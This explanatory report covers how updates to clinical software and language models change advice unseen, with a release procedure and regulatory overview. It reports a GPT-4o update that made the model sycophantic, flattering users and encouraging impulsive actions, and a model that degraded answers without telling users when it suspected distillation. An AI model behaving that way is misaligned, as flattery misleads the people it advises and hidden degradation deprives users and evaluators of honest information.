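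*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* examined delays in the US veterans' health system. Deactivated radiology codes failed to trigger notifications, and a software upgrade lost recall appointments. In another case, a clinician had chosen to receive notifications only for abnormal results. The system had no cut-off for "abnormal" for one laboratory test, so an abnormal result produced no notification and the clinician missed it. This failure required both the filter and the missing cut-off, so an assessor who checked only the clinician's setting would have found nothing wrong.

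According to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, changes in clinical recommendations, working practices, hospital policy and software releases can cause alerts to malfunction. A hospital therefore has to monitor its alerts even when nobody has changed their rules.

Counting alerts each week can reveal a sudden stop, but a slow decline is harder to see. The hospital could compare the number of alerts with the number of patients taking the drug. It must not count those patients using the same drug code as the alert, or patients with the new code will be missing from both counts and the comparison will look normal. The hospital could also test the system every night with an invented patient who should trigger the alert, using the drug code that doctors currently prescribe with.

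### Language models that changed behind the same name

Users of an online language model usually can't see which version produced an answer. The developers' own accounts show how differently they have informed users about changes:

| Change | Start | What the developer told users |
|---|---|---|
| Update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | No advance announcement and few details in the release notes; a full account on 2 May, after the withdrawal |
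| Automatic choice of model in GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | At launch, that the system would choose a model for them |
| Faults in the systems that run Claude | 5 August 2025 | Status notices in September and a full account on 17 September |
| Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 | At its launch in 2026 | No notice with the altered answers; an apology and a promise of visible switching by 11 June |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

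OpenAI's tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User trials that measure approval can miss sycophancy, because people may prefer an adviser that agrees with them.

OpenAI concluded on Sunday, three days after the rollout of the GPT-4o update began, that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). For a while, two users could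 therefore get different versions under the same name. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

With GPT-5, the model that answers can change from one question to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a "router" that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reach their usage limit, smaller models take over. OpenAI also keeps training the router on data such as when users switch models themselves, so the rule for choosing a model changes too.

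OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they no longer had to choose a model for each task. This is convenient, but the active model is a mode, and a user who knows that a router exists still may not know which model gave a particular answer. A user who gets a poor answer may blame the question when the cause is a usage limit. The new models also replaced older ones that people had learned to use. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* lists a successor for each of six models, including GPT-4o, and reports that OpenAI planned to withdraw the old ones.

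In Anthropic's case, nobody had intended to change the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes weeks of degraded answers to three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

- From 5 August, the system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the system distributed traffic.
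- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into computer code.
- A change deployed at about the same time exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, which could make the model discard the most likely next word fragment.

The third fault resembles the new surprises that Rushby's model checker found after each repair. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a second problem.

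Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. In a status notice of 9 September, reproduced in IsDown's *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told users that it had resolved two separate problems. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second problem had also affected another model, Opus 3.

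In 2026, the main issue was whether users could see that a safeguard had changed their answer. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had altered its answers without notice when a request looked like distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations. Anthropic apologised and said that such requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would be able to see the switch. However, visible safeguards are easier to test for people who want to get around them.

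Anthropic has since described similar arrangements for other blocked requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a notice that users receive when a cybersecurity safeguard blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a visible switch to Opus 5 for biology requests. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that switching works the same way in every product where Opus 5 is available.

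An organisation that builds its own tool on such a model has to pass the information on to users. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the software receives a marker when the model refuses, and developers can have another model answer automatically. If a hospital's supplier sets this up but does not display the switch, the doctor will see an ordinary answer with no sign that it came from a different model. This may be rare, as the supplier WaveSpeed relays an Anthropic figure that the safeguards act in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. But questions from an infectious disease clinic may trigger a biology safeguard much more often than average.

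### A release procedure

A developer or buyer can reduce these risks by treating every change that could alter advice as a release. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the version of everything that affects the output, including the model, its instructions, thresholds, code lists, and the rules for routing and fallback. A product name is not enough.
2. Replay past cases through the old and new versions, running each case several times if the answers vary at random.
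3. Review the negative flips by severity and look for kinds of case in which they cluster.
4. Let experienced users try the new version on stored cases, and measure their decisions as well as whether they detect the changes.
5. Tell users before the release which kinds of advice will change, including those that will get worse.
6. Release the version to a small group first, with measures that can detect the failures that matter.
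7. Keep the old version ready, and decide beforehand what would make you return to it.

To find the negative flips among replayed cases, experts need to judge only the cases on which the versions disagree. In the table of 1,000 cases, they would judge 170 disagreements to find the 60 negative flips. If the tool gives only two possible answers, every disagreement is a flip in one direction or the other. With more than two, some disagreements would be between two wrong answers.

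For the hospital assistant that marks patients "see now" or "routine check", the review might produce these invented results:

| Negative flip | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A patient who can wait now gets "see now" | 45 | Check that nurses have time for the additional visits |
| An urgent patient now gets "routine check", but another alarm would reveal the danger | 12 | Correct it if possible and warn nurses |
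| An urgent patient now gets "routine check", and nothing else would reveal the danger | 3 | Hold the release until the developer has dealt with them |

Holding a release can also put patients at risk. If the 110 corrected cases include ten equally dangerous mistakes by the old version, patients remain exposed to those mistakes during the delay. The developer should look for something that the three new failures have in common, such as a missing laboratory result. A simple rule could then keep the old recommendation for such patients while everyone else benefits from the new version. The developer has to replay the cases again with this rule in place, because it is a change too.

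A replay can also miss rare but dangerous negative flips. If none of 1,000 representative cases shows one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. On a ward where the assistant makes 720 estimates a day, that is about two a day. Developers should therefore deliberately add difficult cases to the replay, but leave them out when estimating how often flips will occur in normal use.

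Both the trial and the notice should cover the kinds of case that users trust most, because users are least likely to check those. Telling the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example only that accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent would give her a reason to check less, when she needs to know that the new version makes more mistakes on elderly patients.

A small first release can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, a group that makes 50 requests has a 67 per cent chance of never encountering it. The group would need to make about 370 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, and somebody would still have to recognise it. If the fault keeps affecting the same people, as one did at Anthropic, the number of users matters more than the number of requests. Anthropic deployed changes to small groups first, and has since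 committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Restoring an earlier version is also a change for users. People who have adapted to the new version need a notice when the old one returns, and doctors may have to review decisions they made while the new version was in use. They can find those decisions only if the tool stores the version with each piece of advice.

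Buyers of an online model control only some of these steps. They can ask for a dated version and for a period in which the old and new versions are both available. But a dated version would not have protected them from Anthropic's faults, because those arose outside the model. Buyers can detect some such changes by running the same test cases every day and checking whether the answers vary more than usual.

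### What the rules require

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes together with the device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce changes that follow it without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may require a new application.

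The plan fits the release procedure well because the maker has to decide how to test an update before knowing the result. But the US legal definition of a medical device excludes some clinical decision support software whose recommendations clinicians can review independently, so a hospital cannot assume that its tool has such a plan.

The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, such a change will require a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The provider must describe these planned changes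 in the instructions for use.

An update can therefore surprise users without being a substantial modification. A new threshold that the provider planned from the start may change hundreds of recommendations without requiring a new assessment. Even if the provider described the change in the instructions two years earlier, users still need a notice in the week it takes effect.

European aviation guidance is more cautious about learning systems. In 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works with them. The paper covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not models that continue to learn in operation. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires air traffic service providers to notify their authority of planned changes. Both this requirement and the safety assessment apply to conventional software too,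 so a new threshold in a conflict detector can require an assessment even if the tool contains no AI.

None of these texts sets a maximum number of negative flips. A version that gets 850 of 1,000 cases right could meet a requirement for overall accuracy while getting 60 wrong that the previous version got right. A buyer who wants to see such cases should ask for them in the contract.
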